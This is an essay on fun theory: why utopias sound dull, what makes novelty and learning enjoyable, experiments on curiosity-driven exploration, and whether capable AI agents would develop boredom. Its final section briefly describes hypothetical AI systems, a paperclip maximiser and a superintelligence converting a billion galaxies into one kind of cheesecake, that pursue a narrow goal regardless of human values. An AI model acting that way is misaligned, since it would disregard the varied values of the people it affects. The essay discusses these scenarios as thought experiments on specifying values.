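# Fun theory: what makes exploration, challenge and companionship valuable, and whether it can be specified

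## What fun theory asks and where it came from

Fun theory is the study of what would make a very long or very prosperous life enjoyable and worthwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, sketched it on a web page in 2002 and developed it in a series of essays in the winter of 2008–2009. It starts from the old worry that a perfect or endless life would be boring. Some critics infer this from descriptions of perfect worlds, nearly all of which sound dull. According to the wiki entry *Fun Theory* on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essays, conservatives routinely treat the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument against extending the human lifespan.

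### Why utopias sound dull

Yudkowsky takes his version of the complaint from George Orwell, who published it under the pen name John Freeman (1943) in a Christmas essay for the socialist weekly *Tribune*. Orwell went through the best-known utopias. H. G. Wells had imagined a world without war, dirt, disease or overwork. Everyone agrees that those things should go, but Orwell doubted that anybody wanted to live in such a world. William Morris's *News from Nowhere* left him with an impression of "watery melancholy". Jonathan Swift wrote convincingly about human vice, but the best he could offer as a picture of virtue was the Houyhnhnms of *Gulliver's Travels*, rational horses who never quarrel, feel no passion and seem rather glad to die. Descriptions of Heaven were no better, since preachers who could describe Hell in detail fell back on words like "bliss" for Heaven.

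Orwell's explanation was that happiness depends on contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* enjoy their dinner because for once they have enough to eat. Medieval spring songs celebrated fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. A Heaven of endless rest and golden streets appealed to people who were poor and overworked. Orwell compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache, who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. This kind of happiness is relief, and it wears off once it becomes permanent because there is nothing left to contrast it with.

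Orwell's evidence is literary, so it supports less than critics of long life want it to. Authors' failure to describe lasting happiness suggests that it is hard to describe, but no novel can settle whether people could live happily without unhappiness for contrast. Orwell still thought a better world was worth pursuing. He wanted socialists to aim at human brotherhood, with happiness as a by-product, and advised them not to try to foresee the result in detail. Yudkowsky agrees that utopias are dull but, against Orwell's advice, treats the dullness as a design failure and tries to work out what the designers left out.

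He also gave a different diagnosis in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* (2008). According to a later summary, he blamed the habit of imagining a single moment of good news ("You don't have to work anymore!") instead of a typical moment ten years later. He shortened the delay in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), where a tired, poor peasant hears about the streets of gold and the author's job is to picture the peasant's day two months later.

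In an invented example of the test, a clerk learns that she will never need to earn money again. Her first free morning is delightful and easy to imagine. To describe a Tuesday ten weeks later, an author has to decide what she gets up for, whom she will see, what could go wrong, and whether anything she does matters to anybody else. The phrase "no more work" specifies none of these details. The test is good at exposing such gaps, but it gives no evidence about how a real clerk would feel on that Tuesday, because whoever runs it is only imagining her.

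Both writers use the Christian Heaven as their standard example of a failed utopia, perhaps too readily. A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* who had spent two years at a bible college pointed out that the closing chapters of Revelation, the main biblical description of Heaven, contain no endless hymn-singing. Another reader replied that the target was the popular picture. The disagreement between Orwell and Yudkowsky matters more for fun theory. If people enjoy things only by contrast with something worse, any permanent good will fade, and no utopia can work, whatever it contains. Fun theory therefore needs at least some enjoyments that are not a form of relief.

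### From a web page to thirty-one laws

Yudkowsky (2002) opened *Singularity Fun Theory* by asking how much fun the universe contains, how fun depends on intelligence, and whether eternal life would be boring. (The "Singularity" is a hypothetical point at which minds smarter than human ones transform the world.) He reasoned that a single activity would be enough to answer pessimists, provided that people would recognise it as fun and it never ran out. His candidate was solving complex, novel problems that break down into smaller problems, with emotional rewards for the steps as well as for the final success. He offered no mathematics, and he admitted that the discussion was "rather shaky" in presuming that future minds would keep part of the human architecture.

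He also told novelists not to expect any help from the theory. He argued that human emotions evolved in a hostile universe, so stories set in our own world would keep making more emotional sense to present-day readers than stories set in a safe one.

Yudkowsky published his essays on fun theory between 17 December 2008 and 26 January 2009. LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists titles such as "Complex Novelty", "Living By Your Own Strength", "In Praise of Boredom" and "Sympathetic Minds". The final essay, *31 Laws of Fun*, gives the advice without the theory, for any "would-be author or futurist" who wants to imagine a world where people might want to live.

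They are laws only in a playful sense. Many are instructions to a designer, such as to replace low-quality drudgery with high-quality challenge rather than abolish work. Others warn against artificially perfect romantic partners or against assuming that more options always help. One is a quotation from the self-help author Timothy Ferriss, who says that the opposite of happiness is boredom. Two draw on Orwell: a good utopia should be loud enough to wake the neighbours, and if its inhabitants have no spontaneous gaiety, something is wrong that the state cannot fix by hiring a few clowns.

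Some of the laws are in tension. People should make their own destinies, but they should not have to live with constant, dangerous temptation, where one lapse of will can ruin them. Yet once they are strong enough to harm themselves without outside help, stopping them may be too much interference. Yudkowsky leaves how to satisfy all the laws at once as an exercise for the reader. He also concedes that the list is incomplete, since he happened not to write about humour.

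The list also mixes advice about stories with advice about worlds, and the two sometimes differ. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a real society would do better to abolish all pain or only the pointless and unendurable kind, but he thinks a story can only do the latter. In *Eutopia is Scary*, another essay in the series, he adds that authors fail because they try to make their utopias comforting and safe, when a better future would discomfort us because it is better. His example in *31 Laws of Fun* is Benjamin Franklin, who would find parts of the present delightful and others horrifying. This weakens the test of imagination. If a good future may repel people at first sight, a reader's distaste or enthusiasm is poor evidence of whether a future is good.

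What was all this for? One purpose was morale. If nobody can picture a future worth living in, people may lose the motivation to work towards one. The other was to show how many things go into a good life. Yudkowsky, in *Fun Theory*, his short description of the sequence, calls it "a concrete theory of transhuman values" and places it within the complexity of value thesis, the view that what people care about has many parts and no simple formula. Contributors to the LessWrong entry name aesthetic stimulation, pleasure, love, social interaction, learning and challenge, and say there is much more. They describe it as a common mistake to pull out one element and maximise it alone. Their example is "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, which would give people bliss for ever and nothing else. (Yudkowsky saw a use in religious argument too: anyone who can describe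 a world better suited to freedom and self-reliance than ours has an answer to the claim that God permits evil for the sake of those goods.)

The two purposes require very different evidence. For morale, one convincing example of an inexhaustible and enjoyable life would be enough, and the 2002 page was meant to provide one. To establish that novelty, for example, is a separate component of value, one has to show that a life without it would be worse and that more of the other components would not make up for the loss. Most of the laws are claims of this second kind, supported by an appeal to the reader's own reaction.

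### Means, ends and evolved drives

Such assertions depend on the distinction between terminal values, which a person wants for their own sake, and instrumental values, which a person wants because they help to get something else. A reader of Yudkowsky's *High Challenge* (2008) gave cleaning the toilet as an example of an instrumental value. You do not like doing it, but you want the toilet to be clean, and you would stop if it cleaned itself. Someone else may want to do the same chore even when it isn't needed. Another reader recalled a character in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels who waits on tables and cleans up in a café because he is happy serving people, although machines in his society could do all the work.

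Economists and computer scientists often describe an agent's terminal values with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as possible. Suppose a function gives 5 to an evening with friends and 3 to an evening alone with a book. An agent with this function will take a bus across town to see the friends, but the ride is only instrumental. It has no number of its own, and the agent would stop taking it if the friends moved next door. Outcomes can be whole histories as well as end states, so a function may score winning a game differently from being handed the trophy. Real people do not carry such a table in their heads, but the idealisation is useful because whoever writes the numbers must decide what counts as an end.

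Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that human ends came from evolution turning means into ends. Fifty thousand years ago, fat was far more valuable than lettuce to a person trying to stay alive. People who liked the taste of fat ate more of it when they could find it, survived more often, and left more children who liked it too. None of them needed to want children in order to want fat. Selection acted on the taste, and people inherited it. They kept liking fat after food became plentiful and the benefit disappeared. His view of nutrition, in which lettuce is good and fat is bad, is crude, but the argument only requires that people still like the taste when it no longer benefits them, and the popularity of crisps suggests that they do.

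Enjoying food, then, served reproduction, but the eater values it for its own sake. Fun theory extends the pattern to curiosity, the wish for challenge and affection for other people. The evolutionary origin of these wants does not show that they are disguised wants for offspring, nor does it settle whether people should keep them or give them up. The LessWrong entry mentions bloodlust as something people might on reflection prefer to be without, and bloodlust may well have evolved just as love did, so deciding which wants to keep requires some further standard.

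### Three senses of "valuable"

For Yudkowsky, that standard is reflection. LessWrong's guide to the sequence puts it as a question to the reader: "On reflection, don't you think this is what you would actually want?" A good deal of confusion about fun comes from treating enjoyment, pursuit and endorsement as the same thing. A person enjoys an activity if it is pleasant while it lasts, pursues it if they choose it for its own sake, and endorses it if they judge, with time and good information, that it deserves a place in their life.

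The comments on *High Challenge* include an everyday case of someone choosing an activity for its own sake and enjoying it, without it being clear that the time was well spent. One man, fairly wealthy and fit by his own account, had spent just over 1,000 hours in three years on *World of Warcraft*, an online game in which players fight, collect gold and build up their characters. He could have chosen almost any other amusement, and apparently played for no reason beyond the game itself. He attributed his enjoyment to clear goals, visible progress and a trickle of rewards that seemed to him "akin to wireheading". He also noted that his wife might call the hours wasted.

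Her verdict is not the player's own endorsement, which is what counts here. A second commenter judged his own play. He played a great deal for a year, with some success, then quit, partly because the game took too much time and partly because he enjoyed making progress less. Only the second reason is a loss of pleasure, since a person can give the first while still enjoying every evening of play. A third player kept going for a while after the repetitive stretches began to annoy him, and wrote scripts to play those parts for him. He still chose the game, but automated the parts he wanted only as a means to an end.

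These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment on an essay about games, so they show that the senses can diverge but not how often they do. Still, anyone judging by hours played would have thought all three players were content. The opposite mismatch is also possible, and the second of the 31 laws warns against filling a utopia with activities that people think they ought to enjoy but don't.

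Reflection has its own difficulties, as readers' comments on Franklin's imagined visit showed. One reader asked how we know the world has improved since Franklin's time, when he might be horrified because some of it is horrifying. A second answered that what would shock him is either truly bad, like nuclear weapons, or the result of lifting taboos that had kept people from fulfilling their terminal values. A third said that the people who held those taboos probably counted them among their terminal values. If two generations reflect and disagree, reflection by itself cannot determine which is right, and the 31 laws don't resolve the question.

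Yudkowsky's list therefore leaves a lot unexplained. It includes novelty, difficulty, self-direction and other people among the ingredients of a good life, but it has only a sentence or two on how each comes to be enjoyable, and little on whether people want it in all three senses or just one. It is also unclear in what form anyone could give such values to a machine, and readers of *31 Laws of Fun* soon began arguing about that. One thought that listing everything a good world should contain would take far too long, and suggested listing what to keep out instead. Another replied that one could write a procedure that takes any item and returns "include" or "exclude", with conditions and probabilities if needed. It remains unclear whether anyone could write that procedure for novelty or friendship, and what would happen to the variety people enjoy if a powerful system then produced as much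 as it could of whatever the procedure included.

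## How novelty and learning become enjoyable

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that an activity is novel as long as the person doing it can still learn something from it. Once they have learned everything it offers, it is no longer novel, and they should find it boring. Yudkowsky's example is playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever. A programmer could make every round look different by changing the shade of the pixels, but the player would still be playing the same game, with nothing left to learn.

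Breathing is an awkward case for this definition, because nobody learns anything from it, yet nobody wants to tire of it. Yudkowsky therefore exempts repetition at two levels. The lowest level includes breathing, cell division and obeying the laws of physics, which allow so little variation that people can't help repeating them, and which support everything else they do. The highest level includes very general activities, such as thinking or changing one's beliefs to fit the evidence. Somebody who has been thinking for forty years still has an immense range of things to think about, and would hardly be the same person without thinking. To illustrate boredom at this level, Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who, halfway through a run of discoveries, gets bored with learning from observation and decides to believe whatever people post on 4chan, an anonymous web forum. He thinks people should look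 for novelty between the two levels, in specific games, problems and discoveries.

Where a mind draws the upper boundary may depend on how much of itself it can see. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game because the positions and opponents keep changing. Then it sees its own program and finds that it has always run the same routine of evaluating the position, sorting the possible moves, picking the best and starting again. He admits a small, unreasonable fear that fully understanding intelligence would spoil everything for him in the same way. He doesn't expect this, since he already knows roughly how learning works and hasn't tired of it. A mind that could edit itself might also exempt its most general routines from boredom, or stop noticing them.

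Several readers thought the two exemptions were unnecessary. One suggested that people don't get bored with something they do only as a means, or do without noticing, which covers both breathing and the constant jumping in a Mario game. This rule is simpler than Yudkowsky's, but it can't be right as stated, because plenty of paid work is a means to an end and still bores the people who do it. Another reader offered a better version from the game-design website Lostgarden, which says that people tolerate repetition roughly in proportion to how much they expect it to lead to something enjoyable later. Jumping stays tolerable because it gets the player to platforms they haven't reached before.

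Yudkowsky is asking how boredom ought to work over a very long life, not describing how it works today. He suspects that human emotions respond to cruder cues, such as repetition, surprise and effort. Experiments can test whether people already enjoy learning, but not whether they should tire of anything they have stopped learning from, which is a matter for reflection.

### Compression progress and learning progress

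Computer scientists have worked on a formal version of the idea since 1990, because they wanted machines that would explore without being told what to look for. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an observer that stores everything it senses and keeps trying to encode the record in fewer bits. Any regularity it finds makes the encoding shorter. For example, someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can replace long records of falling apples with a short formula and a few corrections. Each time the observer shortens the encoding, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved.

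Suppose a listener hears a piece of music 64 bars long and at first needs 20 bits to remember each bar, or 1,280 bits in total. On the second hearing, she notices that the piece is a 16-bar tune played four times. She can now store the tune in 320 bits and the instruction to repeat it in about 10 more. Her reward is the saving of about 950 bits. If she finds no further pattern on the third hearing, her reward is zero, even though the piece is as well made as before.

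Schmidhuber writes the reward as

r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h(≤ t + 1)) − C(p(t + 1), h(≤ t + 1))

Here h is the whole history of observations up to that moment, p(t) is the observer's method of compression before the latest learning, and p(t + 1) is the method afterwards. C is the number of bits each method needs. Subtraction is the obvious way to compare the two numbers, but he allows others. Both methods must compress the same history. Otherwise an observer could earn a reward by turning from a busy street to a blank wall, which takes fewer bits to describe even if the observer has learned nothing.

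He also uses the idea to separate beauty from interest. Something is beautiful to an observer, on his account, if the observer can describe it briefly, and it is interesting while the description is still getting shorter. If B is the beauty of some data D to an observer in state O at time t, then its interest I is proportional to the rate of change of beauty:

I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

A face or a proof can therefore remain beautiful after it has become boring. This is a thin theory of beauty, and Schmidhuber himself narrows it by setting aside the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss. Its account of interest closely fits Yudkowsky's definition. On this account, people are bored when they have nothing left to learn. Someone who always sits in the dark can soon predict everything, and someone watching a screen of random dots will never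 be able to predict anything.

Whether anything is left to learn depends on the learner as well as the data. The digits of π look random, and someone who only counts how often each digit follows another will never predict the next one better than by guessing. But a short program can produce them all. A person who knows some mathematics may therefore find an absorbing puzzle in data that is only noise to someone else.

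The French roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleague Frédéric Kaplan proposed a simpler measure, which needs no count of bits. According to the review *The Curious U*, their hypothesis is that the human brain tracks how fast its competence at a task is changing and adjusts motivation to match. In symbols,

C_i ∝ LP_i

where C_i is now a person's curiosity about task i, and LP_i is the learning progress on it, estimated from recent performance. Engineers first used the measure because it was cheap to compute. Only later did researchers show that it gives the best possible result under certain assumptions.

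The hypothesis does not specify how to estimate progress. *The Curious U* lists several quite different ways it could be measured, and the choice between them can reverse a prediction. Suppose a pianist returns to a piece after a year and plays it worse each day for a week. If only improvement counts, her progress is negative and the hypothesis predicts that she will give up. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring the sign, which implies that a rapid decline would attract her as strongly as a rapid improvement. They also call for new experiments to decide between the interpretations.

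### Why a reward for error fails

Rewarding a learner for being wrong can lead it to keep practising something it can't learn, even though people are often wrong about things they have yet to learn. In a constructed example, a learner can practise three activities. It has mastered the first, where its error stays at 0.05. The second is learnable, and its error starts at 0.60 and falls by a third with each round of practice. The third is pure noise, like guessing a coin toss, and its error stays at 0.50 however long the learner practises.

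| Rounds of practice on the learnable activity | Error | Progress in the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A learner that seeks error begins with the learnable activity, which has the highest error, 0.60. After one round, that error has dropped to 0.40, below the 0.50 for coin tosses. The learner therefore switches to coin tosses and never returns to the only activity where it could improve.

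A learner that seeks progress has to try each activity for a round before it can compare them. It finds no change in the mastered activity or the noise, and an improvement of 0.20 in the learnable one. It returns to the learnable activity and stays while the improvement shrinks from 0.13 to 0.03. If it can't reduce the error below 0.05, progress then stops, and it has no reason to prefer any of the three activities. It needs a fourth activity, and this need is roughly what Yudkowsky means by boredom.

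The example simplifies the second learner's task by giving it exact figures. Real learners have to estimate their error from a handful of attempts, and luck can look like improvement. Someone who guesses fifteen coin tosses will typically do about 20 percentage points better in one half of the series than in the other, by chance alone. Over a long period these false gains and losses cancel out, but not if the learner counts gains and losses alike, as Chartouny and colleagues recommend. Their version therefore needs some other protection against noise.

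### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first curious system, in 1990, received rewards in proportion to its prediction errors. He optimistically assumed that it would improve wherever its errors were large. By 1991 he had seen that such a system would concentrate on whatever was random or too hard for it to learn, so he added a second network that learned to predict how much the first would change. Noise gave the first network wildly varying targets but changed it little in the long run. The second network therefore learned to predict little change from noise, and the system got little reward for observing it.

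In 1995 he and his colleagues tried another solution, basing the reward on how far an observation shifted the system's probabilities. In 1997 they set two programs to bet against each other on the outcomes of experiments, so that a program could profit only if it had learned a regularity that its opponent had not. Later researchers developed the 1995 approach further. The survey in *Decision, Inference, and Information* covers rewards for expected information gain, for the change in an agent's beliefs and for learning progress.

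The problem reappeared in larger neural networks as the "noisy TV" problem, in which a curious agent finds a television showing random images and cannot stop watching. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 paper by Yuri Burda and three co-authors for this problem. That paper also introduced random network distillation, a way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is to an agent, which programmers still use to make agents explore.

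Lidayan and colleagues found something similar in a game without a television. They trained agents to explore *Crafter*, a simplified relative of *Minecraft* in which players gather food, make tools and fight monsters. One type of agent, APT, was rewarded for entropy, meaning the variety of situations it visited. Another, NovelD, used random network distillation to find the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations, and was rewarded there. The researchers then scored the agents on the variety that mattered to a player: what the character was facing, what it carried, and whether its health had improved. Although APT was rewarded for variety, it scored lower on this measure than the other trained agents.

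The researchers suggest that the raw display varied in too many meaningless ways, such as the exact arrangement of the trees, so an agent could find endless novelty without discovering how to make a pickaxe. Adults with no more than 20 minutes of play explored further than either type of agent had after a million steps of training, though the adults already knew what trees and axes are for. Lidayan and colleagues propose giving agents a more abstract picture of the world that leaves out meaningless details. Yudkowsky's point about the colour of the pixels applies here too, because a reward for novelty works only if the learner can already tell which differences matter.

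### What people choose to explore

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people are any better at ignoring noise, using an experiment very like the three-activity example. Oudeyer was on the team, so this was partly a test of his own theory. They recruited 400 people online, paid each a dollar regardless of results, and analysed data from 382. On each trial, a participant picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw one member of the family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right.

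In the easiest family, one visible feature determined which food a monster liked. For example, a red monster with a big flame might like fries, and one with a small flame might like salad. The second family added an irrelevant feature. In the third, the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the computer chose the answer at random every time. Everyone practised each family for 15 trials and then chose freely among them for 250 more. The researchers asked 196 participants to learn as much as possible across all the families and warned them of a test at the end. They told the other 186 to play whichever families they liked.

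The participants who expected a test spent 37 per cent of their free trials on the random family, where an even split would have been 25 per cent. Many presumably took a high error rate as a sign that they needed more practice. The participants without a goal spent 23 per cent of their trials on it and most often chose the easiest family, at 33 per cent. Even so, without being asked to learn anything, 120 of these 186 people mastered at least two of the three learnable families, and 52 mastered all three.

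To find out what drove the choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's record:

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

U is the attraction of a family at a given moment. PC is the proportion of correct guesses in the last 15 trials with that family, and LP is the difference in PC between the earlier and later parts of those trials. The two weights show how much each measure mattered to a given person. For more than 70 per cent of people in each group, the formula with both measures fitted their choices better than a formula with either one alone, even after a penalty for the extra weight.

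Some participants behaved like the error-seeking learner. They preferred families they often got wrong, paid little attention to progress, and drifted towards the random family after about 80 trials. Others followed progress and mostly avoided this drift. Of the progress-followers, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, against 35 per cent of the error-seekers. This comparison may overstate the support for the theory, because the researchers sorted people by the same choices that produced the results. Someone who stuck with the third family out of stubbornness and eventually mastered it would also look like a progress-follower in the data.

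On average, participants gave progress very little weight. On a scale from −1 to 1, the mean weight was 0.08 in the group without a goal and 0.06 in the group expecting a test, and individual weights varied so widely that many must have been negative. The experiment shows that many people's choices are sensitive to progress, but some of them seem to have been avoiding it.

Poli, Meyer and colleagues found a similar sensitivity with a different task in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*. They let people move between environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences of events. People stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there, and when they left, they tended to go where they expected to make progress. How new a place looked also influenced them. This suggests that Yudkowsky was partly right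 to suspect that present-day boredom depends on surface cues, though by his standard a mere change of appearance shouldn't count as novelty.

People in these experiments could choose what to do, but they had little reason to stop because they had agreed to finish a set task, whereas players of a commercial game can stop at any moment. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyses data from 29,493 anonymous players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, and longer chains of combinations lead to life, humans and Frankenstein's Monster. There are 720 elements to find, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. The game awards no prizes, but the average player tried 158 combinations, 16 players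 tried more than 10,000, and nine found every element.

Brändle and colleagues compared two explanations. The first was that players reduce uncertainty by trying whatever they have used least. The researchers gave each element an uncertainty value

U_e = √(log T / (t_e + 1))

where T is the number of attempts so far and t_e is how often the player has used that element. The second explanation was empowerment, which here means wanting things that make more things possible. "Human" can lead to 83 further elements and "alien" to only one, so making a human is far more empowering.

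Both explanations helped account for the players' choices. Players were also more likely to use a new element immediately if it could lead to many others, which was barely true of simulated random play. They were more likely to keep playing after making such empowering elements. Recent successes by themselves made them more likely to stop, perhaps because people like to stop after doing well.

Players may also have been drawn to "human" because it is a more interesting word than most others in the game, and their records alone can't rule this out. The researchers then tested simpler versions of the game, and the effect of empowerment disappeared in one without recognisable words. Removing the words took away players' ability to guess what might lead where, along with whatever appeal the words themselves had. The study adds foresight to the idea of learning progress. A player who makes a human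 has learned one fact, and may value it mainly for the discoveries it could lead to.

Lidayan and colleagues studied 24 adults and 26 children playing the game *Crafter*. Adults who gained more control over the game, met more varied situations and gathered more information also reached more of its milestones. Among the children, only control and variety were linked to reaching more milestones. The study can't show that wanting control made anyone explore, since a player who explores well will end up with more control whatever their motives.

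### What people enjoy

Every result so far concerns what people did, and people can pursue an activity without enjoying it. Schmidhuber had only anecdotes about enjoyment. He learned to juggle three balls after the age of 25, managing one second at first, then two, then four. He saw in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved. His small daughter grinned too when she first stood up by herself, but she may have been pleased to be standing, or pleased by her father's attention, rather than by the learning itself.

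He also proposed a test in which researchers would ask people to predict sequences that contain hidden patterns and to rate how rewarding the task felt as they improved. If he is right, the ratings should peak when people are improving fastest and fall when their predictions become perfect or stop getting better.

Ten and colleagues came close to running this experiment, but they asked about interest only after the free choices. People without a goal reported interest in proportion to the time they spent on each family. This is encouraging, but these people may have inferred their interest from their own behaviour, as someone might conclude that she likes a café because she keeps going there. A rating given afterwards also can't show whether interest rose and fell with progress during the task.

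The study *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans* gets a little closer to experience, because participants rated their curiosity before entering each virtual room and their interest after exploring it. In the larger of its two experiments, 60 people spent about half a minute in each room on average. Greater curiosity beforehand went with walking around more widely, and looking around more widely went with finding the room more interesting afterwards. Walking further did not go with greater interest, and may even have gone with less. Wanting to explore was therefore at least partly separate from finding the place rewarding. It isn't clear that looking around made the rooms interesting, since an interesting room gives people more to look at.

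Curiosity may also depend more on what people expect to learn than on the progress they have already made. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes earlier work by Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo, who found that people become curious partly because they judge that further exploration is likely to teach them something. This would help explain why someone can be eager to start a subject in which they have made no progress, but not whether they will enjoy it once they start. There is fairly good evidence that people choose activities where they can learn, but much weaker evidence that learning is what makes those activities enjoyable, because hardly anyone has measured learning and enjoyment together from moment to moment.

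### People who are happy to repeat themselves

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that most people want this kind of novelty. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, he asked whether Yudkowsky had described the human idea of boredom or only his own. Hanson wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. When they want a new car, partner or promotion, he added, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

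One reader replied to Hanson that lives that look identical from a distance may contain a good deal of variety, such as different meals from day to day or a new film at each trip to the cinema, and that the people living them might find a truly static world unbearable. The same reader allowed that the novelty Yudkowsky values could be an ideal that people hold about the distant future but seldom act on from day to day. Others argued that people often learn without calling it learning, as when a footballer perfects his kick, and that much of the fun of video games may come from this kind of learning.

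The experiments give some support to each side. People in the monster experiment who had no goal spent more time on the easiest family than on any other, as Hanson would expect. But most of them also mastered something harder, with no audience and for a fixed payment of a dollar, so status is a poor explanation. *Creative foraging* (Hart, Mayo and colleagues, 2017) found that the same people alternated between repetition and novelty. Players rearranged ten connected squares into new shapes. A player who found that the squares could form letters, for example, would make several letters and then look for another kind of shape. People seem to enjoy using what works for a while, though how long may differ a great deal from one person to another. However, all these tasks were short, and Hanson was talking about careers.

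A later exchange in the thread showed that the claim can be hard to test. One reader said that some people can play *Mario Kart*, a racing game, thousands of times and still love it. Another answered that such players may notice finer details, as he did when he rewatched *King Kong* and saw something new. A third objected that if "novelty" now covers watching the same film over and over, it is time to find another word. The objection is fair, because if anyone who enjoys repetition must by definition be learning something too subtle to see, no observation could count against the theory. To make the theory testable, researchers would have to measure learning separately, for instance by checking whether devoted players are still getting faster and whether they lose interest when they stop improving.

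Some pleasures would probably survive even that test. A reader pointed out that strawberries eaten every six months may never be as good as the first time, but they don't obviously keep getting worse. Forgetting might make a film or a puzzle interesting again, because it leaves something to relearn. It is less likely to explain the strawberries, since most people remember how they taste.

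## Whether every intelligent agent would get bored

If boredom helps any intelligent agent reach its goals, a capable machine would acquire it without anyone building it in, and much of the variety that people enjoy might follow. If boredom is peculiar to humans, it has to go into the specification, meaning any description of what is valued that a machine can act on. Without it, a powerful machine could fill the future with copies of one good thing. Yudkowsky takes the second view. *In Praise of Boredom* includes boredom on a short list of human qualities, along with sympathy and consciousness. He thinks that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value.

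He grants that every agent in an uncertain world has to choose between exploring unknown options and exploiting the best one found so far. An agent that never explored would miss better options. But he denies that this gives it a reason to keep exploring forever or to enjoy exploring.

### Exploring until it stops paying

Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it devotes much of its resources to finding better ways to gather raw materials and make paperclips. As the improvements get smaller, it moves its resources into production and uses the best method it has found over and over. It loses nothing by this repetition, because variety is not part of its goal.

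A constructed example shows how quickly this can happen. An agent picks one option in each round. An untried option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, so it is worth 0.50 on average, and an option keeps its value once the agent has tried it. Suppose the best option so far is worth 0.80. Trying a new one yields 0.30 less on average in the current round. The new option has a one in five chance of being better, by 0.10 on average, so the trial adds an average of 0.02 to each later round. Trying it raises the expected total if more than 15 rounds follow.

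For a best option worth b (at least 0.50), the trial costs b − 1/2 now and gains (1 − b)²/2 in each later round. It therefore pays if the number of later rounds, n, is large enough:

n > (2b − 1) / (1 − b)²

| Best option so far | Cost of one trial | Average gain in each later round | Later rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.08 | more than 1.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.02 | more than 15 |
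| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.005 | more than 80 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.00125 | more than 360 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.00005 | more than 9,800 |

Once trying a new option stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again, because the best option found so far can only improve and the number of remaining rounds can only fall. An agent with 1,000 rounds will explore for about 30 of them on average and repeat itself for the rest. An agent with a million rounds will explore for about 1,000, or 0.1% of its life. In this example, an agent that lives longer explores more in total but spends a larger share of its life repeating itself.

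Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and owns a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy in a million years of experiments, never trying exactly the same cheesecake twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

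Human boredom instead lowers the value of the repeated option itself. Suppose each repetition makes an option worth 0.05 less to the agent. After ten repetitions, the option worth 0.99 has fallen to 0.49, and an average untried option is better. The agent now has a reason to switch even in its last round, when information is useless. People sometimes behave like this. Someone who has eaten six times at the best restaurant in town may try another on the last evening of her holiday, even though she will have no chance to use what she learns.

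Some human boredom may still fit the arithmetic in the table. Yudkowsky wonders in passing whether older people tolerate repetition better because they have less time left to exploit a discovery. If he is right, part of what feels like a wish for novelty rises and falls with the value of information, as it would in the paperclip machine.

### Getting stuck, searching and keeping options open

The commonest objection is that boredom is a general remedy for getting stuck. An agent that repeats a useless action will fail at almost any goal, so almost any agent needs something that makes it stop and try something else. Andreas Elpidorou (2020), in *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, made a similar case in Scientific American. Elpidorou, a philosopher who studies boredom, argued that an agent without it risks wasting resources on unproductive behaviour, and he reported that some AI researchers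 think machines may need a boredom module to learn on their own. (He didn't think this would necessarily be pleasant for anyone, since a bored machine could in theory become self-destructive or even sadistic.)

*Varieties of Doom* (November 2025) gives a modern version of the objection. A language model chooses each word from the words before it, so repeating a word makes another repetition more likely, and the model can end up repeating the same word endlessly. Working agents therefore need some mechanism to break loops. The essay suggests that human boredom may be such a mechanism operating over several timescales, or a drive that increases exploration when learning slows down. On this view, AI systems will almost certainly have some version of boredom. After allowing for versions that people would not value, the essay tentatively puts the probability that AI successors would get bored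 at 90 per cent.

In the worked example, a loop-breaker helps an agent stuck on an option worth 0.30, but it only harms an agent that repeats an option worth 0.99 because it is unlikely to find anything better. The second agent loses about half a point each time the loop-breaker fires. A good designer would therefore make it ignore productive repetition, which is exactly the kind that bores humans. A loop-breaker that only checks for repeated words would also accept changes as trivial as the recoloured pixels in Yudkowsky's *Mario* example. An allowance of 10 per cent for worthless versions of boredom therefore looks small.

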